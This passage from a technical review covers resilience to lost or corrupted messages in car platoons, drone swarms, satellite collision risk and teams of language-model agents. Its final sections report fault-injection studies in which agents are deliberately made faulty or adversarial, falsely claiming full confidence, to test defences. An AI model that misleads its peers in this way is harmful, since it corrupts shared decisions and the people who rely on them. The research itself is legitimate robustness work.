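False messages can trigger the same change of mode. *Distributed attack resilient platooning* tests a method for this on scaled-down car-like robots. A vehicle compares incoming data with its own estimate and switches from CACC to ACC when it detects an attack. A coordinator then rearranges the platoon to isolate the compromised vehicle. The method runs on real hardware, but small robots do not reproduce the momentum and braking of cars at motorway speed.

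### Emergency braking with late messages

The most dangerous case is when the leader has to brake hard while its messages are delayed. Hasan, Balador and colleagues proposed in *Towards Emergency Braking as a Fail-Safe State in Platooning* that the leader first send a warning and wait briefly, so that all vehicles can brake at the same moment. They simulated eight vehicles at 100 km/h with 8 m gaps and 100 other vehicles nearby. Waits of 20 to 60 ms led to collisions in some runs, but no collisions occurred in ten runs with a wait of 80 ms or longer.

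Waiting 0.1 s before braking added 2.8 m of travel, but it allowed the platoon to brake at 12 m/s² without collisions, so the leader stopped within 47 m. Vehicles that braked immediately could avoid collisions only at 8 m/s², and their leader needed 61 m. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of waiting, since most road tyres cannot deliver 12 m/s². With longer gaps of about 16 m, the last two vehicles received no warning during the wait and had to rely on routine messages.

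The group tested busier radio channels in a second study, *Cooperative Automated Emergency Braking for CAVs under Time-Varying Communication Delays* (Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann, 2023). They simulated seven vehicles at 100 km/h among 400 others, each sending 50 messages a second. They compared six ways to brake, with ten runs for each combination of braking method and starting gap. The stopping distances are for platoons with 5 m gaps.

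| Method | What the vehicles do | Collisions | Leader's stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Brake at 8 m/s² as soon as they learn of the hazard | 7 of 10 runs at 5 m, all runs at 10 and 13 m | 61 m |
| Synchronised | Wait 1.12 s, then all brake at 8 m/s² | Some runs | 92 m |
| Synchronised with soft braking | Brake at 3 m/s² during the wait | Some runs | 79 m |
| Rear first | Each vehicle brakes once the one behind confirms that it is braking | None | 95 m |
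| Rear first with soft braking | As above, but brake at 3 m/s² until the confirmation arrives | None | 75 m |
| Graduated | The front brakes most gently and the rear hardest | None | 101 m |

Immediate braking at 8 m/s² with 5 m gaps was safe in the first study but usually failed in the second, because the radio channel was more crowded. A wait of 0.1 s would also have been far too short, since confirmations took an average of 1.0 s to pass from the last vehicle to the leader, compared with 8 ms on an empty road. Repeating the warnings and confirmations 50 times a second instead of 10 cut the average to 0.27 s, even though more messages were lost.

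Synchronised braking requires every vehicle to act at the same time, but the two generals result shows that no protocol can guarantee this over an unreliable link. The rear-first methods only require vehicles to brake in a safe order. A vehicle brakes fully once it receives confirmation that the one behind is already doing so, and a lost confirmation only delays it. However, the delay may cause the leader to hit the obstacle. If no confirmation ever arrived and the leader kept braking at 3 m/s², it would need almost 130 m to stop. Rear-first braking therefore copes better with late messages than with a complete loss of the link.

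Ten runs are too few to establish safety. A method that causes no collisions in ten runs could still cause them in up to about a quarter of cases, at the 95 per cent confidence level. All vehicles in the comparison could also brake equally hard, except where the graduated method deliberately made them differ.

Neither Ploeg and colleagues nor Gunter and colleagues road-tested an emergency stop during a radio failure, so the closest evidence comes from simulations. The simulation results depend on assumptions about the brakes, sensors and radio conditions.

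### Truck platoons

Trucks have come closest to commercial platooning. ENSEMBLE, a European project with seven major truck makers, ran nine test campaigns on test tracks and public roads, according to Chen and Cetinkaya. The campaigns showed that trucks of different brands can drive in one platoon, which most of the car tests did not attempt. Success with a working link does not show that the same trucks would stay safe if they lost it.

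Hasan and colleagues report that researchers proposed a rule for the 2016 European Truck Platooning Challenge that adjusts the spacing between trucks when the radio fails. Zheng and colleagues (2014) tested emergency braking with real vehicles in a study of automated truck platoons. The lead vehicle braked at 4.4 m/s², the middle one at 5.0 and the last at 6.5, which is the graduated method in the table.

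This method lets the vehicles agree on their braking rates before anything fails. From 80 km/h, the three vehicles would need about 56, 49 and 38 m to stop, from front to back. The middle vehicle can therefore start braking 0.3 s after the first, and the last 0.5 s after the middle one, and both will still stop no closer to the vehicle ahead than they began. Each gap temporarily shrinks during the stop, though, by up to about 3 m.

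These allowances are shorter than the response times of 1.7 s or more measured for commercial ACC in ordinary driving, so the trucks would still need faster sensors or a wider gap. The leader also needs 18 m more to stop than it would if it braked at 6.5 m/s². The method suits short platoons, because each added truck must either brake harder than the one ahead or make those in front brake more gently.

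## Simulations and flight tests of drones, and a calculation for satellites

Drones can approach one another from any direction, so each needs to know where its neighbours are going, whereas a vehicle following another in a platoon mainly needs to know when the one ahead will brake. Many groups of drones therefore share their planned paths by radio. A planned path gives a drone's position at each moment for some time ahead, and the other drones treat the drone as a moving obstacle. Two paths can safely cross if the drones reach the crossing at different times.

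### How a late message causes a conflict

Drones replan continually as they fly. If they all had to plan at the same moment, the group would wait for its slowest member, so asynchronous methods let each drone replan whenever it is ready. In MADER, an asynchronous planner from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a drone computes a path that avoids the paths it has received from the others. It then checks the new path against any that arrived during the computation, and makes a very short final check for newer arrivals. If it finds no problem, it broadcasts the new path and starts to fly it.

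This is safe only if messages arrive instantly. Suppose drone A broadcasts a new path and the message takes 100 ms to reach drone B. After 60 ms, B finishes its final check and commits to a path that conflicts with A's. When A's message arrives 40 ms later, both drones are already flying, and neither has checked its path against the other's. In *Robust MADER*, Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2022) distinguish four cases by when A's message arrives. B detects the conflict if the message arrives while B is computing its path or doing the main check, but may miss it if the message arrives during the final check or later.

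### Robust MADER

Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, an extended paper with the same title, describe a method that tolerates such delays:

1. The drone computes a new path and checks it against the paths it has received.
2. It broadcasts this path as a candidate but keeps flying its old path, which it knows to be safe.
3. It listens for a set period and checks the candidate against every path that arrives.
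4. If it finds a conflict, it drops the candidate and starts again. Otherwise it commits to the candidate and announces this.

Until a neighbour announces its choice, a drone has to avoid both the neighbour's old path and its candidate.

The guarantee's only condition is that the listening period must be at least as long as the longest possible message delay. Suppose A broadcasts its candidate before B does. B then listens for at least as long as A's message can take, so it receives A's candidate before committing to its own. One of the two drones therefore always detects the conflict in time. Kondo and colleagues confirm this for all 12 combinations of sending and arrival times.

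The two generals result concerns messages that may never arrive, so it does not rule out such a guarantee. But the condition also means that Kondo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover total link loss. A drone that hears nothing during the listening period goes ahead, so if the link failed completely, every drone could keep committing to unchecked paths.

To test the method, they simulated ten drones that started in a circle and swapped places at up to 10 m/s. They added a fixed delay to every message and ran each method 100 times per delay. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision.

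| Added delay | Robust MADER | MADER | EGO-Swarm | EDG-Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100 | 95 | 34 | 100 |
| 50 ms | 100 | 92 | 27 | 100 |
| 100 ms | 100 | 87 | 27 | 99 |
| 200 ms | 100 | 72 | 48 | 99 |
| 300 ms | 100 | 70 | 29 | 99 |

MADER, the next best fully asynchronous method, averaged 83 per cent. EDG-Team did almost as well as Robust MADER, but in crowded areas it switches to joint planning by a central computer, which would fail if the computer lost its link. The listening period in these runs was always 75 ms longer than the added delay, so Robust MADER's perfect score confirms the proof but doesn't show what happens when delays exceed the listening period.

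Kondo and colleagues flew Robust MADER 17 times indoors, mostly with six drones, using a motion-capture system to supply the positions. In 12 of these flights, the drones used a mesh network, in which they send messages directly to one another. Delays on the mesh averaged 49.8 ms but reached 483 ms. They exceeded the 50 ms listening period about a quarter of the time, yet no drones collided.

A late message is dangerous only if the two paths also conflict, so a few short flights could easily miss that combination. A drone flying at 3 m/s, the top speed in the mesh flights without obstacles, covers about 1.4 m in 483 ms, almost twice the width of the 0.8 m safety box around each drone. To restore the guarantee, the drones would have to listen almost ten times as long before each change of path.

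In three of the six-drone flights, a hardware fault left one drone able to receive paths but not send its own. It avoided the others, and nothing collided. So the group can avoid collisions when one drone can receive but not send, though two such drones would not receive each other's paths.

Robust MADER makes the drones safer but slower. On a network with a central router, its drones stood still for an average of 9.7 s in each one-minute flight, compared with 2.5 s under MADER. However, there were seven potential collisions in the five MADER flights and none in the five Robust MADER flights. In simulations with ten moving obstacles and a delay of 50 ms, the average journey took 15.8 s instead of 10.5 s. The drones can also block one another completely, which happened in about 1 per cent of the simulated runs at the two shortest delays.

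### When a message never arrives

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning for Multirotors* (Toumieh, 2023), drones delay replanning when messages are missing. They share a clock and may replan every 100 ms. A drone skips its turn if it has no unused path from a neighbour, or if it calculates that a neighbour has not yet received the drone's latest path. Meanwhile it follows its old path, which always ends at a standstill. In the main test a path lasts 0.9 s, so if all messages stopped, the drones would come to a hover within a second, on paths they had already checked against one another.

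Toumieh simulated ten drones swapping places, with 100 runs at each of three delays up to 100 ms, and recorded no collisions. At 100 ms the average flight took 7.1 s, compared with 10.4 s for the 2022 version of Robust MADER. Toumieh took the Robust MADER figures from the earlier paper instead of running both methods on the same computer, but the difference is large.

One weakness of waiting is that a single silent drone can halt all its neighbours, which can then halt theirs. The method also assumes that delays are equal in both directions, which is false when a radio can receive but not send. Finally, a drone waits only for neighbours within communication range, so it would start moving again if it mistook a failed link for a neighbour that had flown out of range.

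Another approach gives each drone its own region of space, called a Voronoi cell, which contains all the points closer to it than to any other drone. The boundary between two neighbours is the plane halfway between them, and a buffered Voronoi cell also keeps each drone a set distance back from that plane. If both drones stay within their buffered cells, they cannot collide, whatever routes they take.

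This normally requires both drones to use the same plane, which is difficult if each replans at its own pace and some messages go missing. In 2022, Senbaslar and Sukhatme proposed an asynchronous version in which drones must also stay on their own side of planes from earlier rounds of planning. A drone that misses an update can then rely on an older plane. According to Kondo and colleagues, this guarantees safety despite both delayed and lost messages, without requiring anyone to know the longest delay.

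In exchange, the drones have less room to move, because an old plane can still keep a drone out of space that its neighbour has already left. Kondo and colleagues add that the method guarantees separation only at certain points along each path, and that its developers tested it only in simulation, with at most four drones. Toumieh notes that it does not handle obstacles. The method has the broadest guarantee against message loss but some of the least experimental evidence.

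### Avoiding neighbours without messages

Drones can also locate their neighbours with cameras, laser scanners or other onboard sensors. This removes the risk of link loss, but a sensor shows only where a neighbour is and how it has moved so far. If a neighbour can accelerate at 3 m/s², a prediction that assumes constant speed may be wrong by 1.5 m after one second. Drones that do not share their planned paths must therefore fly further apart or more slowly. According to Kondo and colleagues, researchers have tested sensor-based methods mainly on ground robots because sensing in three dimensions is harder.

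Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures*, simulated a collision filter of this kind based on buffered Voronoi cells. At each step, a drone may move only to a position q that satisfies

(q − m) · u ≥ r + ε

for every neighbour it senses. Here m is the midpoint between the two drones, u is a vector of length 1 pointing from the neighbour towards the drone, r is the drone's radius, and ε is the furthest that noise can push it off course in one step. The left side is the drone's distance from the dividing plane.

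With a radius of 1 unit and noise of up to 0.14, each drone aims for a point at least 1.14 units from the plane, so their target positions are at least 2.28 units apart. Noise can bring the drones up to 0.28 units closer, which leaves at least 2 units between their centres, so at worst they touch.

Drones collided in all 720 runs without the filter and in none of the matching runs with it. Across all the experiments, drones overlapped in only five of the 21,088 runs of Horaira's controller, and by less than 1 per cent of their diameter. Four of those five runs had traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, where a drone may have no permitted position left. The filter made the drones 14 to 23 per cent slower to get into formation.

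The rule would be harder to follow with real drones, because the simulated ones have no momentum and can stop or reverse within one step. Horaira suggests a drone radius of 0.25 m and ten steps a second, which gives a top speed of 2.5 m/s. At that scale, drones need to sense one another only when their centres are about 1.4 m apart, which leaves a 0.9 m gap. Two real drones meeting head-on at 2.5 m/s each and braking at 5 m/s² would together need 1.25 m to stop, which is more than that gap. The simulation also assumes exact sensing in two dimensions.

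| Method | What a drone does if a message does not arrive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust MADER | Commits to its new path after the listening period | More stops and longer journeys |
| Toumieh's planner | Keeps its old path, which ends at a standstill | One silent drone can halt its neighbours |
| Asynchronous Voronoi cells | Stays within older boundaries | Less room to move |
| Voronoi filter with sensors only | Carries on, because it uses no messages | Slower flight, and jams in dense groups |

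### Drones that disappear without warning

In Horaira's simulations, the drones do use radio for something else, which is deciding who goes where. Their task is to form a picture, as in a drone light show, but no drone knows how many others there are, and drones can vanish without sending an error signal. A drone that takes a place in the picture broadcasts a claim to it. Neighbours pass the claim on, and it fades unless its owner renews it:

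strength = starting strength × 2^(−age / h),

where age is the time since the last renewal and h is the half-life. No one has to announce that a drone has failed, because its claims fade everywhere, even in parts of the group that are cut off. Unlike a lease, a claim does not need a central computer to grant it.

Horaira ran 240 simulations of 34 drones under the hardest conditions. Half of all messages were lost, each drone could see only part of the picture, and the radio range was so short that the group could split. The drones formed the picture in 95 per cent of the runs. A comparison method in which claims never expired, so that a wrong claim could block a place permanently, succeeded about 5 per cent of the time.

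The fading claims account for much of this result. The controller also used ideas from the behaviour of ant colonies and bird flocks, but a simpler method with the same fading claims did at least as well when both were tuned equally.

As with a timeout, a shorter half-life would speed up repairs but cause more false alarms. In the main configuration, the half-life was about 18 steps, or 1.8 s on Horaira's scale. A settled drone could move into a vacated place only after the old claim had fallen below 5 per cent of full strength, which took about 79 steps. Under normal conditions, when half the swarm vanished, the survivors restored 90 per cent of the most important places in 96 per cent of runs. This took a median of 186 steps, or almost 19 s, compared with 27 steps for a central planner with perfect information.

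The result reversed at the shortest radio range with 80 per cent of messages lost. The method whose claims never expired succeeded in 97 per cent of runs, and Horaira's in 77 per cent. When almost no messages get through, a drone's silence is weak evidence that it has failed.

The simulated message losses were independent, which favours the fading claims. If half of all messages are lost this way, a drone misses 18 in a row from the same neighbour only about once in 260,000 tries. But a jammer could easily silence a working drone for 1.8 s, and another drone might then take its place. The two would not necessarily collide, because the filter that keeps them apart does not depend on who holds which claim. The filter also does not use the neighbours' messages, so it does not need the trimmed averaging that protects a group from false values.

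### Losing satellite positioning

A drone can also lose track of its own position. Most outdoor drones rely on satellite positioning, and a jammer can block it for a whole group at once. A drone that then navigates by its motion sensors accumulates position errors, so several drones may drift in different directions and collide.

In *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (Horyna, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the drones use one another as reference points. Each drone measures where its neighbours are relative to itself, calculates where it should be among them, and steers towards that point while matching their motion. The control method uses no messages. The drones cannot detect a movement they all share from relative measurements, so the group may still drift, but it stays together.

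In an outdoor test, three hovering drones switched to the fallback at the same moment. The group drifted 100 m, at up to 7 m/s, without a collision. In ten simulated runs with four drones, the group also stayed together, whereas drones that each relied on their own sensors drifted apart. A group of eight drifted more slowly than a group of four, because the errors of individual drones partly cancelled out.

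The flights tested the control method but not the sensors it would need. To avoid risking expensive laser scanners, Horyna and colleagues calculated the drones' relative positions from satellite data that the drones shared, and added noise to imitate a scanner. The drones therefore still depended on satellite positioning and shared data. They also flew about 10 m apart with no obstacles to avoid. A drift of 7 m/s would be dangerous near buildings or people.

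This fallback works in the unusual case where the whole group needs it at once. It should work better when only some drones need it, because any drone that still knows its position gives the others a fixed reference. In another simulation, a single drone used the method while its neighbours hovered normally, and its position and speed estimates stayed within the expected error.

### The CRASH Clock

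Satellites cannot stop and wait for a link to return. Those in low Earth orbit circle the planet about every 90 minutes, and when two pass close to each other, their relative speed is typically about 10 km/s. They avoid collisions by manoeuvring in advance. The satellites in SpaceX's Starlink internet network made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, or about one every 1.8 minutes.

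Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, estimate how soon a collision could happen if all manoeuvres stopped. They call this estimate the CRASH Clock (Collision Realization And Significant Harm). It resembles a platoon's time margin, but covers every tracked object in low Earth orbit.

The method treats satellites like molecules in a gas. Thiele and colleagues divide the space around the Earth into shells 1 km thick and use the public catalogue of orbits to calculate how many objects each shell contains per cubic kilometre. For one type of object, the expected number of collisions per second in a shell is

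½ × n² × A × v × V,

where n is the number of objects per cubic kilometre, V the volume of the shell, v the average relative speed and A the collision area. The factor ½ prevents each pair from being counted twice. Similar terms cover collisions between different types, such as satellites and debris. The clock is 1 divided by the total rate for all shells.

The satellite calculation uses the example of a layer 30 km thick at an altitude of 550 km, where many Starlink satellites fly. The layer contains about 3,600 satellites, or 2 for every 10 million km³. An approach within 10 m counts as a possible collision, which gives each satellite a collision area of about 300 m². At 10 km/s, that area sweeps out about 260 km³ a day, so one satellite comes that close to another about once in 50 years. With 3,600 satellites, and two involved in each encounter, an approach this close would happen somewhere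 in the layer about every 11 days.

For all of low Earth orbit, the clock was 164 days in January 2018 and 5.5 days in June 2025. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, gave 121 and 2.8 days, which the researchers corrected in January 2026 after feedback. Newer values come from the paper's latest update and the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page. The last column gives the chance of at least one possible collision within 24 hours, calculated as 1 − e^(−1 / clock in days).

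| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1.0% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The value for May 2026 is close to the original 2.8 days, but the two are not comparable because they come from different calculations. The drop since June 2025 comes from new satellites. The 17 per cent figure is the chance that any two tracked objects come dangerously close if all manoeuvres have stopped. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* wrongly gives it as the risk to the average satellite.

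The result depends heavily on what counts as a possible collision. Thiele and colleagues use a distance of 10 m for two satellites because some are almost 30 m long and could tumble if they lost control of their orientation. With 4.8 m, based on the average size of satellites in large constellations, and a similar reduction for debris, the clock for June 2025 rises to 23 days. That is still a steep fall from 701 days in 2018 on the same measure. The clock also leaves out debris too small to track. In an article for Stuff, the researchers put this at more than a million potentially lethal pieces.

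Real constellations are also more orderly than a gas, because operators space their satellites to avoid conflicts. To check whether this matters, Thiele and colleagues simulated the actual orbits and found approaches within 100 m every 42 minutes, compared with every 60 minutes from the formula. The gas model therefore seems adequate at that distance, though the simulation left out air resistance and did not measure how often objects pass within 10 m.

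The clock gives an average time, whereas the usable margin in the two-car example is a worst case. In the simulation, a satellite and a piece of debris passed within 30 m of each other in the first three hours. A clock of 2.5 days is therefore not enough for an operator who needs two days to restore control, because the chance of a possible collision within those two days is 55 per cent.

The clock also assumes a broader failure than a lost link, in which either no satellite can manoeuvre or control its orientation, or operators no longer know accurately where objects are. A satellite that lost contact with the ground might still avoid others for a while, using its own thrusters and recent orbit data, so a lost link alone would probably leave more time.

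But uncoordinated manoeuvres can make collisions harder to predict. During a solar storm in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days to maintain their altitude. The storm had made air resistance unpredictable, and having so many satellites change course at once made it even harder to assess which ones might collide.

Thiele and colleagues also describe failures that are more like link loss. They attribute the 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 mainly to operators having too little information about planned manoeuvres. In 2019, a fault in SpaceX's alert system kept its staff from seeing that a collision risk was rising, and the European Space Agency had to move its satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite. As with the drones, one side could prevent a collision because it still had the information the other had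 missed.

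## Fault-injection experiments on teams of language-model agents

Cars and drones mostly exchange numbers in a fixed format, so a receiver can immediately detect a missing speed or position. Language-model agents exchange much of their information in ordinary language, where missing information is harder to detect.

In a typical team, a planner agent sends a worker agent a request, such as "find out what happened to order 412". The worker uses tools such as a web browser or a database, which return observations. It summarises these and sends the summary as evidence to a verifier, which checks it and passes it to the agent that makes the final decision. Suppose the worker reports that a customer placed the order on 3 May, paid on 4 May and cancelled on 6 May. If the cancellation is lost in transit, the verifier receives a readable and accurate account of a paid order. It finds nothing wrong,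 and the team ships goods that the customer no longer wants.

### 29,000 runs with damaged messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied such faults in more than 29,000 runs. Their agents worked on 100 tasks from five areas: online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. Each team ran on one of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B) and had one of three structures:

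- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a decision agent.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs a worker, receives its evidence, checks it and decides.
- **Flat:** the same chain as in the sequential team, but the worker's evidence also goes directly to the decision agent.

The researchers intercepted messages at the request, the observation or the handoff of evidence, and left the agents unchanged. The main experiment used six faults: a lost request, and evidence that was lost, late, out of date, altered or incomplete. They ran every combination three times, and the fault reached its target in 15,882 runs.

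Of these runs, 80.2 per cent failed. The failure rate was lowest for late messages, at 73.4 per cent, and highest for incomplete ones, at 85.5 per cent. These rates include tasks that a team would have failed anyway. For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues also required the expected evidence to support the final answer. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the run counted as a failure even though the team gave the right answer.

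That rule is strict, but it makes sense when someone has to rely on the answer without checking it. It means the 80.2 per cent figure is not the share of wrong answers.

### Which failures are silent

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the team fails the task without having rejected the damaged message or stopped. Their records were complete enough to classify 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total. Of these, 20.7 per cent were silent, but the share varied greatly between faults.

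| Fault | What the receiver gets | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lost | Nothing | 0% |
| Evidence late | Nothing before the deadline | 0% |
| Request lost | Nothing | 2.3% |
| Evidence out of date | An earlier message | 10.0% |
| Evidence altered | A readable message with a changed meaning | 26.3% |
| Evidence incomplete | A readable message with parts missing | 76.2% |

An agent that needs a message before it can continue will stop or reach its time limit if nothing arrives, and either event leaves a trace. If only part of the message arrives, the agent continues with what it has. The message-delivery software doesn't detect the missing part because it checks whether a message is readable, not whether it contains everything the task needs.

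A timeout therefore misses the faults that are most often silent, because an agent that has received half a message is no longer waiting.

Faults in the underlying network are also hard to recognise from what an agent sees. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network itself in a separate set of 3,600 runs, and more than a third of these showed none of the symptoms they tracked. A fixed network delay showed up as a late message in 58.3 per cent of runs and as a timeout in the other 41.7 per cent. Packet loss, broken connections and temporary partitions also caused timeouts, so an agent that times out cannot tell which fault occurred.

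### Why the flat team did better

With a fault injected, the flat team completed 53.0 per cent of its runs, the sequential team 3.3 per cent and the hierarchical team 3.2 per cent. The overall failure rate of 80.2 per cent therefore averages two structures that almost always failed and one that failed about half the time.

In the flat team, the decision agent also received the evidence directly from the worker, and the researchers left this second path intact. The evidence therefore still reached the decision agent if the message to the verifier was lost. Five of the six faults in the main experiment occurred at points where this second path helps.

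A further comparison also included lost observations. The flat team's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of the other two when evidence was lost, but the difference was less than one point when a request or an observation was lost, because the worker had no evidence to send along either path. If messages were lost equally often at all three points, the flat team's advantage would average about 22 points, less than half of what the main experiment suggests.

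A team can also recover by getting the information again. Website administration shows this most clearly, because the worker reads pages repeatedly until it has what it needs. These are the success rates of the teams that used DeepSeek, for tasks they completed when nothing went wrong:

| Message lost | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Observation | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
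| Evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

In 82 of the 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost observation, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The worker had finished reading by the time the evidence was handed over, and no team went back to look again. A late fault was therefore worse than the same fault earlier in the task, unless the evidence had a second path. In three of the other areas, the workers did not read anything again after a lost request or observation, and every such run failed.

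The second path barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 per cent of the sequential team's runs and 16.6 per cent of the flat team's. Because the flat team had far fewer failures of other kinds, more than half of its failures were silent. In software repair and office work, the flat team failed every time the verifier received incomplete evidence, although a complete copy had gone directly to the decision agent. The team apparently did not use that copy to fill the gap.

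The most harmful fault also depends on the task. Altered evidence made the flat team fail 99.6 per cent of its shopping runs but only 3.1 per cent of its software repairs. A designer who tests a team on only one kind of task may therefore protect it against the wrong fault.

Changing the model made much less difference than changing the team's structure. Zhou and colleagues compared 1,408 cases that were run with every model and structure. Switching models fixed 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of the failed runs, while switching to the flat structure fixed 19.3 to 27.0 per cent. The comparison covered only small and mid-sized models, so it doesn't show what a much stronger one would do. A better model cannot recover evidence that never reaches it, but it might detect that a report is incomplete.

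### Resending, checking and looking again

Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection in another 1,098 runs. The first resends a request that has had no effect and ignores duplicates. Ignoring duplicates is essential because a missing reply does not show whether the request was lost too. If the worker has already placed an order, a second request could make it place another. Retries consistently produced duplicate messages in the network tests.

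The second kind checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires. If something is missing or inconsistent, the team rereads the source.

Of 106 runs that had failed without protection, resending messages rescued 67.9 per cent and evidence checks rescued the other 32.1 per cent, with no overlap. Resending raised the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent when messages were lost or duplicated, but it hardly helped when evidence was damaged. Evidence checks raised the success rate from 55.6 to 100 per cent when evidence was incomplete.

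On forum tasks where the injected fault was incomplete evidence, evidence checks raised the team's success rate from 44.4 to 77.8 per cent, the same rate as without any fault.

The checks also revealed errors that a test of final results alone would have missed. In one set of runs, the flat team completed every task, but in 97.2 per cent of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

Recovery fails when the fault affects every path. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, without and with both kinds of protection.

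| Where the evidence is corrupted | Sequential team | Flat team |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0, then 18 | 18, then 18 |
| First handoff and every attempt to recover | 0, then 0 | 18, then 18 |
| Every path | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

A perfect score over 18 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15 per cent. The scores of zero are more informative because their cause is clear. Once every path delivers corrupted evidence, asking again produces more of it. The team can still stop and report that it has no reliable answer, which is often an acceptable fallback for software.

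The protection adds little overhead if the team rereads the source only when a check fails. This approach saved two network requests per fault-free run compared with rereading every time, or about 15 per cent for the sequential team. The checks require someone to specify in advance what complete evidence looks like, which is feasible for an order number and a date but much harder for an open-ended research summary.

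### An earlier experiment in which hierarchy did best

Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team did as badly as their sequential one. An earlier paper, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), had found hierarchy to be the most robust structure. It tested six existing agent systems, two for each structure, on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. The experiments date from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

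The experimenters made one agent in each team faulty. In some runs they rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, and in others they inserted errors into its messages. Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points on average, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. The average loss was largest in programming, at 22.6 points, and smallest in translation, at 4.7.

The two studies use "hierarchical" and "flat" for different designs. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, several agents work on the same problem and a higher-level agent compares their answers. In one, two agents debate and a third judges. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor has only one worker and nothing to compare that worker's evidence with. Their flat team has a second copy of the worker's evidence, whereas in one of Huang and colleagues' flat systems two agents simply take turns.

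If a message is lost, sending a second copy is enough, because the worker still has the evidence. Extra copies don't help when the worker itself is faulty, because every copy contains the same mistake. The team then needs a second result from an agent that did the work separately.

### Do independent paths explain both results?

Both studies' results would make sense if a team survives a fault when the information it needs can still arrive by an unaffected path. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. The flat team had an advantage only when the fault struck after its two paths had separated, and lost it when the researchers corrupted both paths. Since the flat team is the sequential team plus one extra path, little else can account for the difference.

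Independent paths explain only some of Huang and colleagues' results. Hierarchical systems may have done best because they compare several answers, which is the reason the researchers give. But each structure was represented by only two systems, which also differed in their instructions and number of agents. Independent paths also don't explain why two agents taking turns would do better than a chain. A more likely reason is that the second agent can send faulty work back for correction, which an agent further down a one-way chain cannot do.

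Other work supports both explanations. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They took the tasks each system could normally solve and measured how many it still solved with a fault. When essential information was missing, a system whose agents shared a record of messages still solved more than 90 per cent, while a pair of agents without such a record solved about 67 per cent. When plans were faulty, a system in which a critic could send work back solved more than 89 per cent, while a one-way pipeline solved as little as 44 per cent. These systems worked on different tasks, so their structures may not explain the whole difference.

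Jia and colleagues also found that communication faults did the least harm, but they tested only repeated, looping and misdirected messages, in which no information disappears. Fixed rules in the software filtered these out, and the system kept more than 93 per cent of its successes. This result therefore does not necessarily contradict that of Zhou and colleagues.

Adding agents does not automatically add independent paths. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents in a tree usually work on different parts of a task, so none can replace another's missing result. Even agents that work on the same question may share a misconception. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed debates between agents running on open models, most of them small or mid-sized. Increasing the team from three to seven agents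 did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents look up evidence, which did not depend on what their peers believed, reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that required several facts.

Extra connections can also spread mistakes. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a single error eventually reached every agent in a team organised around one central agent. When the agents communicated directly with one another, the error spread more slowly but still reached about 98 per cent of them. A second communication path therefore helps only if the receiving agent can tell which of two conflicting messages to trust.

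Pitre and colleagues' comparison of failed and successful debates suggests that many teams of agents cannot recover from errors. In 94.9 per cent of the 3,211 failed debates they examined, the agents did not correct an error or recover from it. Yet 91.2 per cent of a sample of successful debates also contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were about equally common in both groups, but a misunderstanding of the question persisted throughout 60 per cent of the failed debates and only 8 per cent of the successful ones. A language model labelled the debates, though it agreed fairly well with human annotators.

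### Peers that give wrong answers

A team that compares answers needs a way to decide which peers to believe. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposed giving more weight to agents with higher confidence. But a misbehaving agent can simply claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tests an alternative in which every agent judges the others' answers itself:

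1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It scores the answers it receives, ignoring any confidence the senders report.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in light of the rest, and the process repeats.

This method adapts the trimming rule for numbers, using a score in place of a height or speed. In a test with competition mathematics, four honest agents ran on GPT-5.6-sol, and three adversaries gave poor answers and claimed full confidence. After six rounds, the majority of honest agents was right on 93.3 per cent of the problems with this method and 10.0 per cent with the confidence-based method.

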